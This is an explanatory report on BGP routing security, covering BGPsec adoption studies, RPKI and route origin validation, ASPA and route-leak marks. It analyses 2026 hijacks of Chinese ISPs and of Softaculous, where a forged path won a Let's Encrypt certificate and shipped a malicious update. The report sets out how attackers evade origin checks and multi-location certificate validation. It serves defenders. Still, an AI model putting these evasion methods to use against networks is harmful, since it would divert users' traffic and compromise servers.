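Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira estimated how much protection BGPsec and similar protocols would give during this period. They simulated one network attacking another on a September 2012 map of the internet, which included 39,056 networks and the business relationships between them. They assumed that every network already checked who may announce a prefix, so the attacker could not simply claim the victim's addresses. Instead, it falsely claimed to be directly connected to the victim. For every possible pair of attacker and victim, they measured the share of other networks that kept a true route.

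On average, at least 60% of networks chose the legitimate route without any signatures. The attacker's path has to include the victim's number as well as its own, which makes it one step longer than a path that ends at the victim, and many networks choose the shorter path. Signatures could therefore raise that share by at most 40 percentage points.

How much of that they would gain depends on whether networks choose a signed route even when it is longer or more expensive than an unsigned one. A network can't reject all unsigned routes, because some destinations have no others. In an earlier survey of 100 operators, only 10% would have ranked security first. Another 20% would have ranked it after cost but before path length, and 41% would have used it only to choose between routes with the same cost and length. The rest didn't answer.

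| Where networks rank security | Operators who would do this | Most networks that could keep a true route, whoever adopts | Gain for large content providers when about half of networks have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cost and path length | 10% | About 100% | At least 26 points |
| After cost, before path length | 20% | 89% | At least 9.4 points |
| After cost and path length | 41% | 75% | At least 4 points |

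So under the most popular policy, the gain over checking origins alone could never exceed 15 points, whichever networks adopted signatures. In realistic cases it was much smaller. Lychev and colleagues gave signatures to the 13 largest carriers and to those carriers' customers that have no customers of their own, together about 20% of all networks. The protected networks improved by less than 0.2 points on average under either of the two lower rankings.

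The reason is an attack called a protocol downgrade. In one example, a web-hosting company, AS21740, has a direct, signed route to its provider, the large carrier Level 3. An attacker falsely claims to be connected to Level 3, and the claim reaches the hosting company through a peer. The false route is unsigned and four steps long, but the hosting company switches to it even though the signed route is still available, because traffic to a peer is free and traffic to a provider costs money. Large carriers suffer most from this because most networks reach them through paid connections.

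Signatures can even make some networks less safe. In the simulation, a Polish provider without signatures had a short, true route through its upstream provider. The upstream provider then adopted signatures, put security before length, and switched to a longer signed route. The attacker's false path was now shorter, so the Polish provider chose it. This was less common than a network gaining protection from its neighbours' upgrades.

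The results depend on a simplified model of how networks choose routes, and the map is now old. Lychev and colleagues tested one likely weakness by adding 552,933 possible connections between peers that such maps tend to miss, and found almost the same pattern. The signatures themselves can protect routes in this model. When half of all networks had adopted them and put security first, about 97% of networks kept a true route to a protected destination. The gains were small mainly because most operators weren't willing to give up money or shorter paths for security, and an operator who does so early protects relatively few routes.

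### Could incentives or governments change this?

Two of the same researchers had earlier proposed a way to make adoption profitable. *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011) builds on the fact that many internet providers earn more when they carry more customer traffic. If networks that adopt signatures prefer signed routes over otherwise equal unsigned ones, a provider with signed routes can take traffic from a competitor without them. The competitor then has a reason to adopt signatures too.

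They simulated this on a map of about 36,000 networks. The simulation began with ten early adopters: five large carriers (Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent) and five content companies (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight). A provider adopted signatures if it expected that doing so would increase its customer traffic by more than 5%, and it then set up a simpler version for its customers that had no customers of their own. In one case, two providers offered Sprint equally good routes to the same small network. The provider that had been losing the traffic adopted signatures in the first round and won it. The other adopted them in the fourth round to win traffic back.

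By the end, 85% of networks had adopted signatures and 65% of all paths were fully signed. About 20% of providers never adopted them because they had no competition for their customers. Adoption this wide also depended on low costs. When a provider needed a 50% increase in traffic to justify adopting, even 200 well-connected early adopters brought in only 53% of networks, and nearly all of those were small customers whose providers had set up signatures for them.

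The network engineer Randy Bush called this economic model "overly naive to the point of being misleading". He argued that carrying traffic for other providers often costs more than it earns, so a provider might prefer to lose some. In a reply that kept Bush's title, *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, Goldberg (2011) answered that many providers charge by volume and that the scheme only requires most providers to earn some money that way. Security concerns or regulation could add to the effect.

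Bush also objected that signed routing would give the regional registries that allocate addresses power over operators' routes, because it depends on certificates from those registries. He doubted that operators, who had dealt with one another on trust, would think the extra security worth it, and better data on prices couldn't resolve that objection.

Another problem with the plan is that networks in the incentive scheme use signatures only to break ties, a policy under which the later study, by Lychev and colleagues, found a maximum gain of 15 points. The scheme might therefore persuade most networks to install signatures without protecting them very well. Operators could give security a higher priority once most networks had adopted, which would improve protection a great deal, but this second change would have its own drawbacks. The two studies also differ on where to start. The earlier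 one recommends well-connected networks, including the largest carriers, while the later one finds that the next tier down would gain more from adopting early.

Nobody has tried the plan with ten such companies, so the fact that it hasn't happened on its own doesn't refute it. BGPsec has made little progress since 2017. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* names only RPKI and route origin validation (ROV), which checks announcements against RPKI records, as BGP defences with significant real-world adoption. Neither changes BGP's messages or requires routers to perform cryptography, and a network can benefit from them even if some networks along a route haven't adopted them.

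Governments could push networks to adopt signatures where the market hasn't. Gill and colleagues suggested that a government could require its own internet providers to adopt them first, which would bring in several of the largest carriers. The US government has taken up routing security, but mainly through the simpler protection, RPKI. Its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy listed routing security as a priority. In May 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, published proposed rules on it, and in September 2024 the White House released a roadmap that recommended RPKI for all US networks. The roadmap attributed slow adoption to decision-makers who didn't understand the risk, operators who lacked resources or had other priorities, and administrative difficulties with the registries.

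A proposal and a roadmap don't oblige networks to do anything, and even a binding American rule wouldn't apply to most of the world's networks. This limits what the US government could achieve with BGPsec, because a signed path loses its protection when it crosses a foreign network that doesn't sign. RPKI is less affected, because a foreign network that checks announcements can use an American network's records even if the networks in between haven't adopted RPKI.

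## Checking who may announce a route: what partial protection has achieved

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a system outside BGP that stores public, signed records of who may announce each prefix. The regional registries began issuing RPKI certificates in 2011, and by September 2026 about 70% of the prefixes in use had a record that matched their announcement. Simple hijacks of those prefixes now often spread very little. But checking an announcement against these records verifies only the last network in its path, and in a 2026 attack on Chinese internet providers, the attackers switched to false paths that pass this check.

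### Three fields and three verdicts

The holder of a block of addresses signs each record, which is called a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). The ROA lists one or more address prefixes and the number of the network that may announce them. The holder can also set a maximum length for each prefix, which limits how small a block within it the network may announce. Without a maximum length, the network may announce only the exact prefix listed.

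A network that uses the system runs a program that downloads the records, checks their signatures and gives the routers a plain list of prefixes, origins and maximum lengths. The routers then compare announcements with this list, which is called route origin validation (ROV). *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible verdicts. An announcement is valid if at least one record covers its addresses and allows both its origin and its length. It is invalid if records cover the addresses but none allows the announcement. It is "not found" if no record covers the addresses.

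Suppose that in 2008 YouTube had published a ROA for 208.65.152.0/22 with AS36561 as the origin and a maximum length of 24.

| Announced prefix | Origin | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 | AS36561 (YouTube) | Valid | Right origin, allowed length |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | AS36561 (YouTube) | Valid | Right origin, allowed length |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | AS17557 (Pakistan Telecom) | Invalid | Wrong origin |
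| 208.65.153.0/25 | AS36561 (YouTube) | Invalid | Longer than the maximum |
| 208.65.156.0/24 | AS17557 (Pakistan Telecom) | Not found | Outside the /22 |

Without a maximum length, YouTube's own emergency /24 would have been invalid, and networks that check routes would have dropped it. A maximum of 24 allows that response, but it also lets an attacker announce a /24 that counts as valid by writing AS36561 at the end of a false path.

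### Adoption without a common deadline

Operators who check routes usually drop invalid ones and accept those with no ROA, so a network can start checking without cutting off everyone who has yet to publish one. It also doesn't have to wait for every network along a route to adopt the same protection, as it would with BGPsec.

One large carrier can also shield many other networks, because its customers never receive the routes it drops. Angola Cables, which sells connections to networks around the world, appears to have tightened its checks in late April 2026. Tian and colleagues tracked 438 prefixes with invalid announcements in IPv6, the newer address format. On 29 April the number of invalid routes visible through Angola Cables fell from about 200 to about 60, and after 6 May it was between 4 and 20.

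The share of prefixes with valid routes rose by three or four percentage points a year until September 2025, then by more than 16 points in the following year. Much of that last increase came from China. The table gives IPinfo's figures for 28 September of each year.

| What the figure counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes with a valid route, worldwide | 54.0% | 70.3% |
| Older-format (IPv4) addresses in valid routes, worldwide | 53.1% | 65.0% |
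| The same, outside China | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| The same, in China | 3.7% | 83.0% |

Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* traces the Chinese increase to the national registry, CNNIC, which began publishing ROAs for the country's main providers in April 2026. Between 1 April and 20 July, the number of individual authorisations in its records rose from 2,336 to 95,535. One ROA, apparently for China Mobile's main network, grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975. A few large organisations could make this change together in under four months, which is not typical of adoption elsewhere on the internet. Outside China, the share of addresses in valid routes rose by about five percentage points, slightly less than it had the year before.

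Other counts support the trend but differ on the level. According to Kentik, the RPKI Monitor run by the US standards institute NIST shows coverage in Asia and Oceania rising from 55% to 77% during the Chinese rollout. That confirms the regional jump but not the worldwide figure. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put the worldwide share of valid routes at 60.3% in March 2026, before most of the Chinese records existed. IPinfo had counted 54.0% only six months earlier, when its figure was rising slowly, so the two counts probably include somewhat different sets of routes. Changes within one series are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

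All these figures count records, and a record has no effect unless other networks check it. Checking is harder to measure because networks don't have to disclose whether they do it. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* combined three sets of measurements from March 2025 and found 7,275 networks that appeared to check, about 9% of the total. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* cites an estimate that 12.3% of networks have full protection and 36.2% do no checking at all. Counting networks understates adoption in practice, though, because a global carrier counts the same as a single office.

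### How far an invalid route travels

Routers in many networks send the BGP announcements they receive to two public archives. In September 2026, IPinfo found that a typical valid prefix reached 596 of these routers, a typical prefix with no record reached 595, and a typical invalid prefix reached only two. Among invalid prefixes announced by the wrong network, 71% reached just one router.

The gap between 595 and two overstates the effect of filtering, because some invalid announcements were never offered to many networks. In May 2026 someone accused the network AS202734 of hijacking several Chinese carriers. Jacob-Junqi Tian (2026) replied on a network operators' mailing list that a faulty filter had sent internal routes to a public monitoring site, while stricter filters had kept them from the network's real providers. A mistake like this reaches only one or two observers, even if no network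 checks who may announce a route.

Better evidence comes from routes whose verdict changed. Tian, Li and colleagues used traceroutes, tests that list the routers on the way to an address, to see where traffic went. After the routes for 25 prefixes had gone from invalid to valid, they repeated 55,813 of these tests. In 35,864 cases the first test had not shown where the traffic was going, often because it stopped after a few steps. In 91% of those cases, traffic now went towards the announcing network. Each repeated test had the same starting point and destination as the first, so networks had most likely been dropping the route because of its verdict.

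### Hijacks that the victim cannot see

Dropping a false route keeps it out of a network's own routing table, but the network's traffic can still be hijacked further along its path. Suppose network A checks announcements and sends its traffic through C, which doesn't. A hijacker announces a small block inside someone else's prefix. A drops the false route and keeps sending traffic along the true route for the larger block. When the traffic reaches C, C follows the more specific route and passes it to the hijacker, and A can't detect this from its own routing table.

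The stealthy hijacking study found a case that lasted throughout the two months it observed in early 2025. The Singaporean provider SingNet announced 203.127.0.0/16, and a network in another country announced 203.127.225.0/24 without authority. The African carrier SEACOM dropped the /24 but sent traffic for the /16 through Telecom Italia Sparkle, which had accepted the /24, so SEACOM's traffic for those addresses still went to the unauthorised network. The researchers found 110 separate incidents of this kind in those two months. They attributed 67 to poor practice, such as leasing addresses without updating the records, and considered the other 43 more suspicious.

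They also simulated hijacks between all 77,600 networks, with the false route blocked wherever a network checks.

| Hijack of a smaller block inside the victim's prefix | Nobody checks | Checking as in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, and the sender has the false route in its own table | 98.6% | 41.9% |
| Succeeds, but the sender cannot see the false route | 0% | 14.1% |
| Succeeds either way | 98.6% | 56.0% |

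Checking therefore prevented a large share of hijacks but made some of the others harder to notice. Hijacks of the same prefix, where the true and false routes compete, fell from about 35% to 11%. The simulation suggests that hidden hijacks are a temporary problem. Their success rate was 10.5% in October 2023, when far fewer networks seemed to check, and should fall close to zero once more than 40% do. Only 245 networks that accepted false routes accounted for 80% of the cases, so persuading those networks to check would help much sooner than waiting for 40% of all networks to do so.

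Telecom Italia Sparkle appears again in measurements by Tian, Li and colleagues from between April and July 2026. A small provider announced a valid block, and its upstream provider, Telconet Ecuador, announced an invalid smaller block inside it. More than half of the traceroutes went towards the invalid announcement. Many started along the valid route and changed direction at Sparkle.

That case was unusual. Where a valid or unrecorded alternative existed, fewer than 10% of traceroutes went only towards the network with the invalid announcement. Without an alternative, about 25% did. Most of the invalid routes that still attracted a lot of traffic had an innocent explanation. Of the 80 such prefixes without an alternative, 39 were announced by the rightful network in a smaller block than its ROA allowed, and 28 by another network in the same organisation. Some operators may deliberately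 let such routes through to keep their customers connected. This is sensible, but it means a ROA doesn't guarantee that every network will enforce it.

### When the records are wrong

The checks create a new risk that networks will cut themselves off by mistake. Kentik reports that a faulty ROA for North Korea's four address blocks took the country offline.

Records can also disappear, because a ROA expires unless its publisher renews it. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) explains that if the servers that distribute the records are unreachable for too long, an expired ROA normally leaves its prefix with the verdict "not found", so traffic continues without the protection. But if two ROAs cover the prefix and name different networks, and one expires, announcements from the network it named can become invalid, and networks that check will then drop a legitimate route.

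Another worry was that constant changes to the records would make routing unstable. A study by Quinzi, Pelsser and Di Battista, described in Domain Brief's *RPKI verursacht weniger als ein Prozent der BGP-Updates*, attributed 0.116% of IPv4 routing messages to such changes in August 2025, up from 0.069% in May 2024. They counted every message about an affected prefix within three hours of a change, so the true share is probably lower.

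### False origins, then false paths

BGPKIT, which makes tools for analysing BGP data, reconstructed a series of attacks from public archives in *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026). It found that two networks, AS402425 and AS198474, began by announcing other people's addresses as their own.

On 10 June AS402425 announced three /24 blocks, one each from the address space of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. It repeated this on 26 days, usually for a few minutes. On 6 July AS198474 announced ten more blocks, with AS402425 as the next network in the path. The 13 blocks contained 3,328 addresses. None had a ROA, so ROV could not reject the announcements. Each block was smaller than the carrier's own, so networks that accepted the announcement preferred it to the carrier's route.

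The false origins stopped after 7 July. On 19 July a different kind of announcement appeared, with the path "852 41095 402425 4837". The last number belongs to China Unicom, which does hold the addresses, but the path falsely shows AS402425 as directly connected to China Unicom and able to deliver its traffic. ROV checks only the last number in the path, so it gave this route the same result as a genuine one.

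| Dates in 2026 | False claim | Scale | Networks that passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June to 7 July | The addresses belong to AS402425 or AS198474 | 13 prefixes, 3,328 addresses | IPTP, then mainly networks at Singapore exchanges |
| 19 July | AS402425 connects directly to China Unicom | 6 prefixes, about 1.44 million addresses | IPTP |
| 1 August | AS402425 connects directly to China Mobile | 1,294 prefixes | Six networks at once |
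| After that, until 14 October | AS402425 connects directly to the rightful network | 225 prefixes, falling to 76 | Cogent from 18 August |

BGPKIT missed the change at first because it had searched only for announcements that ended in either of the two networks, and it concluded that the attacks were over on 7 July. A search for the two networks' numbers anywhere in a path revealed the rest of the attacks. The later figures come from one snapshot a day, so shorter bursts may be missing.

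On 20 October China's national internet emergency centre, CNCERT, published its own findings, which 凤凰网's *中国多省份用户访问请求异常跳转至博彩网站，调查情况公布* (2026) reproduces in full. People in several provinces who tried to visit ordinary websites had ended up on gambling sites. According to CNCERT, the attackers diverted traffic through AS402425 and altered the replies that give a computer the address for a website's name. Some replies gave the address of a gambling site, and others sent the computer to a malicious server for its next lookup. The attackers had also entered false information in the routing registries, older databases that many providers use to decide which announcements to accept from a customer.

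The sequence shows that the attackers could switch quickly from a method that ROAs can block to one that ROAs can't, but not that ROAs caused the switch. The timing fits that explanation, since CNNIC was publishing records rapidly in those months, and 12 of the 13 original announcements would now be invalid. The new method also gave up the advantage of announcing a smaller block, which would be a strange choice without some pressure. But it covered more than 400 times as many addresses on its first day, which might have been reason enough to switch. The early announcements could also have been a test.

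Money is a plausible motive for sending people to gambling sites, but neither account identifies who was responsible. CNCERT reports that Qorexa Labs, an American company, registered AS402425 in April 2026, and that the company's website describes a bitcoin business. But a registration doesn't prove who controls a network. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes an attacker who used forged identity documents to impersonate a small internet company and get a connection from a multinational provider, then announced false routes through it for a few minutes at a time. Investigators who relied on the registration would have blamed the small company.

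### Listing a network's providers

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) adds a second kind of signed record to RPKI, in which a network lists its providers. Networks can use these lists to check the path a route has taken. An announcement usually starts at the network that holds the addresses, goes up from customers to providers, may cross one link between peers, and then goes down from providers to customers (InfoQ, 2026). A path that goes down and then up again is a leak or a forgery.

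According to Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, how strictly a router checks a route's path depends on which kind of neighbour sent it. If the route comes from a customer or a peer, every earlier step must go from a customer to one of its listed providers. One step that contradicts a record makes the path invalid. If no step contradicts a record but some records are missing, the result is "unknown", and the router accepts the route. A route from a provider gets a looser test because it may already have crossed a peer link and begun passing from providers to customers.

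Suppose AS402425 claims a direct connection to a Chinese carrier and sends the route to Cogent.

1. Cogent applies the strict test. If the carrier has a list of providers and AS402425 is not on it, Cogent rejects the route. If the carrier has no list, Cogent accepts it.
2. If Cogent doesn't check, its customers can still apply the looser test. The step from the carrier to AS402425 could be a peer link. The next step, from AS402425 to Cogent, would then have to go down, which would make Cogent a customer of AS402425.
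3. Cogent has published a record that it has no providers at all, so this is impossible and the customers reject the path.

Cogent's record is one of 70 of this kind. Only eight come from large carriers, but those eight matter most because large carriers are in the middle of many paths. Zhang found that 53 of the 70 networks did not appear in any path in November 2026, so their records currently have no effect. Several other big providers, including Hurricane Electric and Lumen, had not published an ASPA record.

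On 16 November 2026, 4,136 networks had ASPA records. This was more than seven times as many as at the end of 2025, but only about 5% of all networks. The specification was still a draft, although *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* had suggested that it might be published in late 2026. Three of the five regional registries had added support by July, and *ASPA at APNIC* (2026) predicted that the other two would follow by the end of the year.

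Publishing a record is easier than checking one. Free routing programs such as BIRD and OpenBGPD already support the check, according to CHI-NOG's *Fighting Route Leaks at Cloudflare* (2025). But Cisco, a major router manufacturer, was still testing its version with selected customers when *RPKI ASPA* appeared in 2026.

### Marking routes that should go no further

RFC 9234, an IETF standard from 2022, handles leaks more simply. The operators at each end of a connection configure their own network's role in it, such as customer, provider or peer. When a network sends a route to a customer or a peer, it adds a mark called Only to Customer (OTC), which contains the network's own number. After that, networks should pass the route only to customers. If a customer sends a marked route to a provider, the provider's router can recognise the leak and reject it. A network that receives an unmarked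 route from a provider or a peer adds the mark itself, so the system can work even if the sender hasn't adopted it.

The standard is finished, but few networks use it. Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* found only 67 networks setting the mark over three months in 2026. Juniper's routers supported the standard, Cisco planned to add it, and Arista, Nokia and Huawei did not offer it.

Some networks also removed the mark. Cloudflare announced two test prefixes with the mark attached and found that it had disappeared from 33.1% of IPv4 paths. Almost all of those paths crossed Arelion or GTT, two large carriers. Both had been removing unfamiliar data from announcements because badly formed data had caused outages in the past. Arelion began preserving the mark soon after Cloudflare contacted it, while GTT had not yet done so. The carriers may not have noticed that their precaution against outages was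 disabling a defence against another kind of failure, because nothing stopped working.

The mark has no signature, so a dishonest network can simply delete it. RFC 9234 is useful mainly against mistakes.

### What full adoption would still miss

While adoption is partial, an attacker can get past ASPA by adding one of the victim's real providers to the false path. *ASPA at APNIC* notes that this works only if that provider has no ASPA record of its own, and that the extra step lengthens the path, so routers are less likely to choose it. If every network published a record, a router applying the strict test would reject the path.

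Even then, the looser test can accept a false path. ASPA records list a network's providers but not its peers, so a dishonest provider can tell its own customers that it has a peer link to the victim. A provider already carries much of its customers' traffic, which limits the harm, but many customers have two providers, and the false path could draw traffic away from the honest one. BGPsec's signatures would prevent this.

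An attacker can also leave its own number out of the path. Cloudflare's *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* describes a hijack in which the path listed Cloudflare and two Mexican providers, though the traffic never crossed any of them. ASPA does not reject such a path if every listed step is consistent with the records. Routers therefore also need to check that the first number in a path belongs to the neighbour that sent it. This check requires only a setting on the router, without cryptography or records.

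ASPA also treats all of a network's prefixes alike. A company may use one provider for some addresses and another for the rest, but its record lists both providers without specifying which addresses each one serves. If a route for one set of addresses leaks through the other provider, the path still matches the record. Cloudflare's engineers gave this as a reason ASPA did not suit their main network's setup in 2025. They considered moving some services to another network number, so that each number would have a simpler set of providers.

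## From a hijacked route to a malicious software update

In August 2026 an attacker used another false route whose path ended in the right network's number to divert traffic meant for the servers of Softaculous, a company that makes software for web hosts. The attacker then obtained a genuine certificate for the company's websites and sent a malicious update to some users of Virtualizor, its program for managing virtual machines. This one route got the attacker past origin validation, the certificate authority's checks and the encryption on the connection.

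### Two waves in 33 hours

Softaculous's update server and billing site had addresses at Hetzner, a German hosting company (AS24940). Hetzner normally announced them only as part of 162.55.0.0/16, a block of 65,536 addresses. On the evening of 28 August, a smaller block inside it, 162.55.80.0/24, appeared in routing tables around the world with a path ending in "6204 62390 24940". AS62390 is NexonHost, a Romanian hosting company, and AS6204 is Zet.net, NexonHost's provider. The path made NexonHost look like a provider of Hetzner, but Hetzner had not announced the route.

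Virtualizor's own account, *Security Incident* (2026), follows the false route through ten-minute snapshots of 368 routers that report to RIPE NCC. The table combines its counts with times from Madory's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026) and Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Routers using the false route |
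|---|---|---|
| 28 August, 20:57 | The false /24 appears | 271 of 368 at 21:00 |
| 28 August, 21:30 | The attacker's certificate appears in public logs | 214 |
| 29 August, 08:44 | Hetzner announces the same /24 itself | 13 at 08:50, none at 09:00 |
| 29 August, from 14:10 | Hetzner withdraws its /24, which leaves only the /16 | None |
| 29 August, 19:55 | The false route returns with the same path | 270 at 20:00 |
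| 30 August, 05:45 | Hetzner announces its /24 again | 1 at 05:50, none at 06:10 |

The false route kept appearing and disappearing. Only 26 of the 71 snapshots from the first wave show it on at least 145 of the 368 routers, compared with 53 of 59 from the second. Many networks temporarily ignore a route that changes too often, and according to Virtualizor's account, this precaution caused some of the gaps. Some gaps may not be real, because RIPE NCC takes a full record only every eight hours and the snapshots in between can miss routers.

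Hetzner took about 12 hours to respond and, according to Softaculous, did so only after repeated reports. It then announced its own /24, and nearly all of the routers switched back to Hetzner within minutes. Hetzner withdrew the route that afternoon, and the attacker returned about five hours later. Ipregistry argues that a victim should keep such a route in place until the offending network has explained itself, since silence doesn't show that the attacker has given up.

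It is still unclear who sent the false route. Madory thinks it probably came from NexonHost's network, either through a break-in or through a customer who took advantage of weak security there.

### Why the false route counted as valid

Hetzner had published a ROA for the /16 that named AS24940 as the origin and set a maximum length of 24. The attacker passed the origin check by putting 24940 at the end of the path. Only the prefix length could then have exposed the false route, but the ROA allowed a /24.

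A maximum of 24 on a /16 permits the /16 itself, two /17s, four /18s and so on down to 256 /24s, for a total of 511 announcements. Hetzner was using one of them, which left the other 510 available to anyone who forged the origin. An attacker who picked one of those would not have to compete with a genuine route to the same prefix. If Hetzner had left the maximum out, only the /16 would have been valid.

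| Announcement | ROA with a maximum of 24 | ROA without a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzner's usual /16 | Valid | Valid |
| False /24 ending in Hetzner's number | Valid | Invalid |
| False /16 ending in Hetzner's number | Valid | Valid, but competes with the true /16 |
| Hetzner's emergency /24 | Valid | Invalid until Hetzner publishes a second ROA |

The last row is the main argument for a generous maximum, since an operator under attack doesn't want to wait for a new record to reach other networks. Once that record exists, a forged /24 becomes valid again, but by then the true /24 is there to compete with it, which in August was enough to end the diversion almost at once. Without a generous maximum, the emergency response is therefore slower, but an emergency is much less likely. RFC 9319, the IETF's guidance, recommends leaving the maximum out in most cases.

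Hetzner seems to have accepted this view. Ipregistry found that by 3 September Hetzner's ROA allowed only the /16. Amazon had made a similar change after a 2022 attack on Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service on its cloud. Amazon's ROAs at the time of that attack permitted blocks of every size from a /10 to a /24, so the danger was public knowledge four years before the attack on Softaculous.

With the tighter ROA, the attacker could still have forged a path for the whole /16. But in simulations by Lychev and colleagues, at least 60% of networks on average kept the true route when faced with this kind of false path. A false /16 would also have drawn in traffic for many other Hetzner customers, some of whom would presumably have complained long before the 12 hours were up.

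ROAs are still useful against ordinary hijacks. The network security company CURATOR counted one hijack and 11 global route leaks in the third quarter of 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет лихорадит*, SecurityLab.ru). Over the previous year, the number of networks involved in hijacks had fallen by 38.2%, while the number involved in leaks, which ROAs mostly don't address, had fallen by only 6.4%. CURATOR credits the spread of ROAs for the difference. The comparison supports that explanation, since leaks should have fallen as well if operators had simply become more careful.

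### How a diverted connection produced a genuine certificate

After diverting the traffic, the attackers still needed a certificate for the name files.virtualizor.com to deliver an update. Virtualizor's update program used encrypted connections and required that certificate before trusting a server. Certificate authorities issue such certificates, which are separate from those in the RPKI. Browsers and other programs trust these organisations to confirm that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular website.

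An authority has to check that the applicant controls the domain. In one common method, which Cloudflare describes, the applicant puts a text file at a set address on the website and the authority fetches it. If the file is there, the applicant evidently controls the site. The whole process can run without human involvement.

However, the authority's request travels over the same internet as everyone else's, so a false route can misdirect it too. The attacker asked Let's Encrypt, an authority that issues certificates automatically, for a certificate covering 26 of Softaculous's domain names. Let's Encrypt looked up the address and tried to connect to the server there, but the false route took the connection to the attacker's machine, which gave the expected answer. Let's Encrypt issued the certificate, and the attacker's server could then pass as the real one without causing any warning,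 so encryption no longer protected people whose traffic went to the wrong place.

Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton had demonstrated the problem years earlier. In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018), they carried out real BGP attacks and obtained false certificates from the five largest authorities at the time: Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign. They also examined 1.8 million certificates and found that 72% of the domains were on servers in blocks larger than a /24. An attacker could announce a smaller block around any of those servers, as happened at Hetzner.

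Criminals used the method in 2022 against KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. They hijacked a route, used it to get a valid certificate, and then sent the exchange's users malicious code over an encrypted connection. The attack on Softaculous followed the same sequence but delivered its code as a software update for servers, so the victims didn't need to visit a website.

### Why checking from several places did not help

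The standard defence is for an authority to make its request from several widely separated locations at once. If a hijack competes with the true route for the same prefix, some networks follow one and some the other, so the authority should get conflicting answers. Let's Encrypt began testing this in August 2017, after researchers presented one such attack at a conference, according to its *validating challenges from multiple network vantage points* (2017). Birge-Lee and colleagues say their results were a major factor in Let's Encrypt's decision. It adopted the method for real certificates in 2020, and since 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree on rules, has required every authority to use it.

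According to Ipregistry, Let's Encrypt now checks from one main location and four others, and enough of them must agree. Madory and Ipregistry both say this safeguard failed because the false /24 had no competing route, so it spread almost everywhere and enough locations reached the attacker's server to approve the request. They infer this from routing data, not from Let's Encrypt's records of what each location saw, but it fits the numbers well.

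A simple calculation shows how strongly the result depends on the reach of the hijack. Suppose that the main location and at least three of the other four must reach the attacker, and that each does so independently with probability *r*, the share of networks that follow the false route. The chance of a false approval is then

*r* × (*r*⁴ + 4*r*³(1 − *r*))

| Share of networks that follow the false route | Chance of a false approval |
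|---|---|
| 72%, the typical reach of the false /24 when it was active | 49% |
| 40%, about the most to expect from a false /16 on average | 7% |
| 10%, a generous figure for a /24 that most networks reject | 0.04% |

The true chance in August may well have been higher than 49%. Networks without the false route could still have sent their traffic through others that had it, and the locations probably weren't independent. The attacker also needed the route to be widespread only for the short time the checks took.

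Madory argues that a strict ROA would have limited the spread of the hijacked route enough that the location checks could have stopped the certificate from being issued, and the last row of the table supports this. The two defences work well together, but because the ROA was broad, the location checks were unlikely to catch this hijack.

The certificate appeared in public logs 33 minutes after the false route was announced. Authorities publish new certificates in these logs so that anyone can look for ones that should not exist. A company checking the logs for its own domain names could have learned of the certificate about 11 hours before Hetzner acted. Let's Encrypt has since revoked the certificate, but that doesn't help servers that had already installed the update.

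### What the update did

Virtualizor servers that checked for updates during the hijack received a package labelled version 3.2.9.8. According to AlbaHost, a hosting company that found the changes on 5 of its 34 servers, the package installed Java if it was missing, downloaded another program and set it to restart automatically under the name "java-jre-update". It also added the attacker's key to the administrator's account and contacted outside servers for instructions. Each Virtualizor server runs other people's virtual machines, so an attacker who controls one may gain access to many customers' data.

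Softaculous believes that the update reached only "a handful of servers", because a server had to check for updates while its traffic was going to the attacker, and then complete the download. AlbaHost alone accounts for five affected servers. The total is uncertain because the malicious replies came from the attacker's machine and left nothing in Softaculous's own logs. Softaculous therefore told every Virtualizor operator to check for the service and replace their access keys.

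The update program installed the package because, in Softaculous's words, it "did not yet cryptographically verify update packages". In such verification, the developer signs each package with a private key, and every copy of the program already contains the matching public key. If anyone changes the package, the signature no longer matches and the program does not install it. This protection does not depend on the route the package took or the certificate of the server that sent it.

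Virtualizor 3.2.9.9, released on 1 September, included a scanner for signs of the attack, but the developers still listed signing as future work. Antipov reports that by late October they had signed the packages and the server's other replies. Signing the replies matters because an update program also has to check which version is current, and an attacker who can forge that reply might offer an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw.

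### Who could have stopped it

Any of several organisations could have broken the chain, most of them without waiting for anyone else.

| Protection | Who had to provide it | On 28 August 2026 | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a customer's announcements | Zet.net | Apparently absent | Would have stopped the route at its first provider |
| ROA without a maximum length | Hetzner | Maximum set to 24 | Would have made the false /24 invalid |
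| Signed list of providers (ASPA) | Hetzner, plus networks that check it | Not published | Would have exposed the false link to NexonHost |
| Certificate checks from several locations | Let's Encrypt | In use | Failed, probably because the route spread so widely |
| Signed updates | Softaculous | Absent | Would have made servers refuse the package |

The filter is the oldest of these ideas and needs no cryptography. Providers can build one from public lists of the networks that each customer serves. On a RIPE mailing list for network operators (2026), participants pointed out that neither NexonHost's list nor Zet.net's had included Hetzner in the previous month, and concluded that nobody had filtered the announcement. One replied that there are no generic tools for this, and that many organisations update their filters by hand or accept everything until their first serious incident. Zet.net's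 neighbours didn't catch the route either, and it spread through 16 of them, including the large carriers Orange and GTT.

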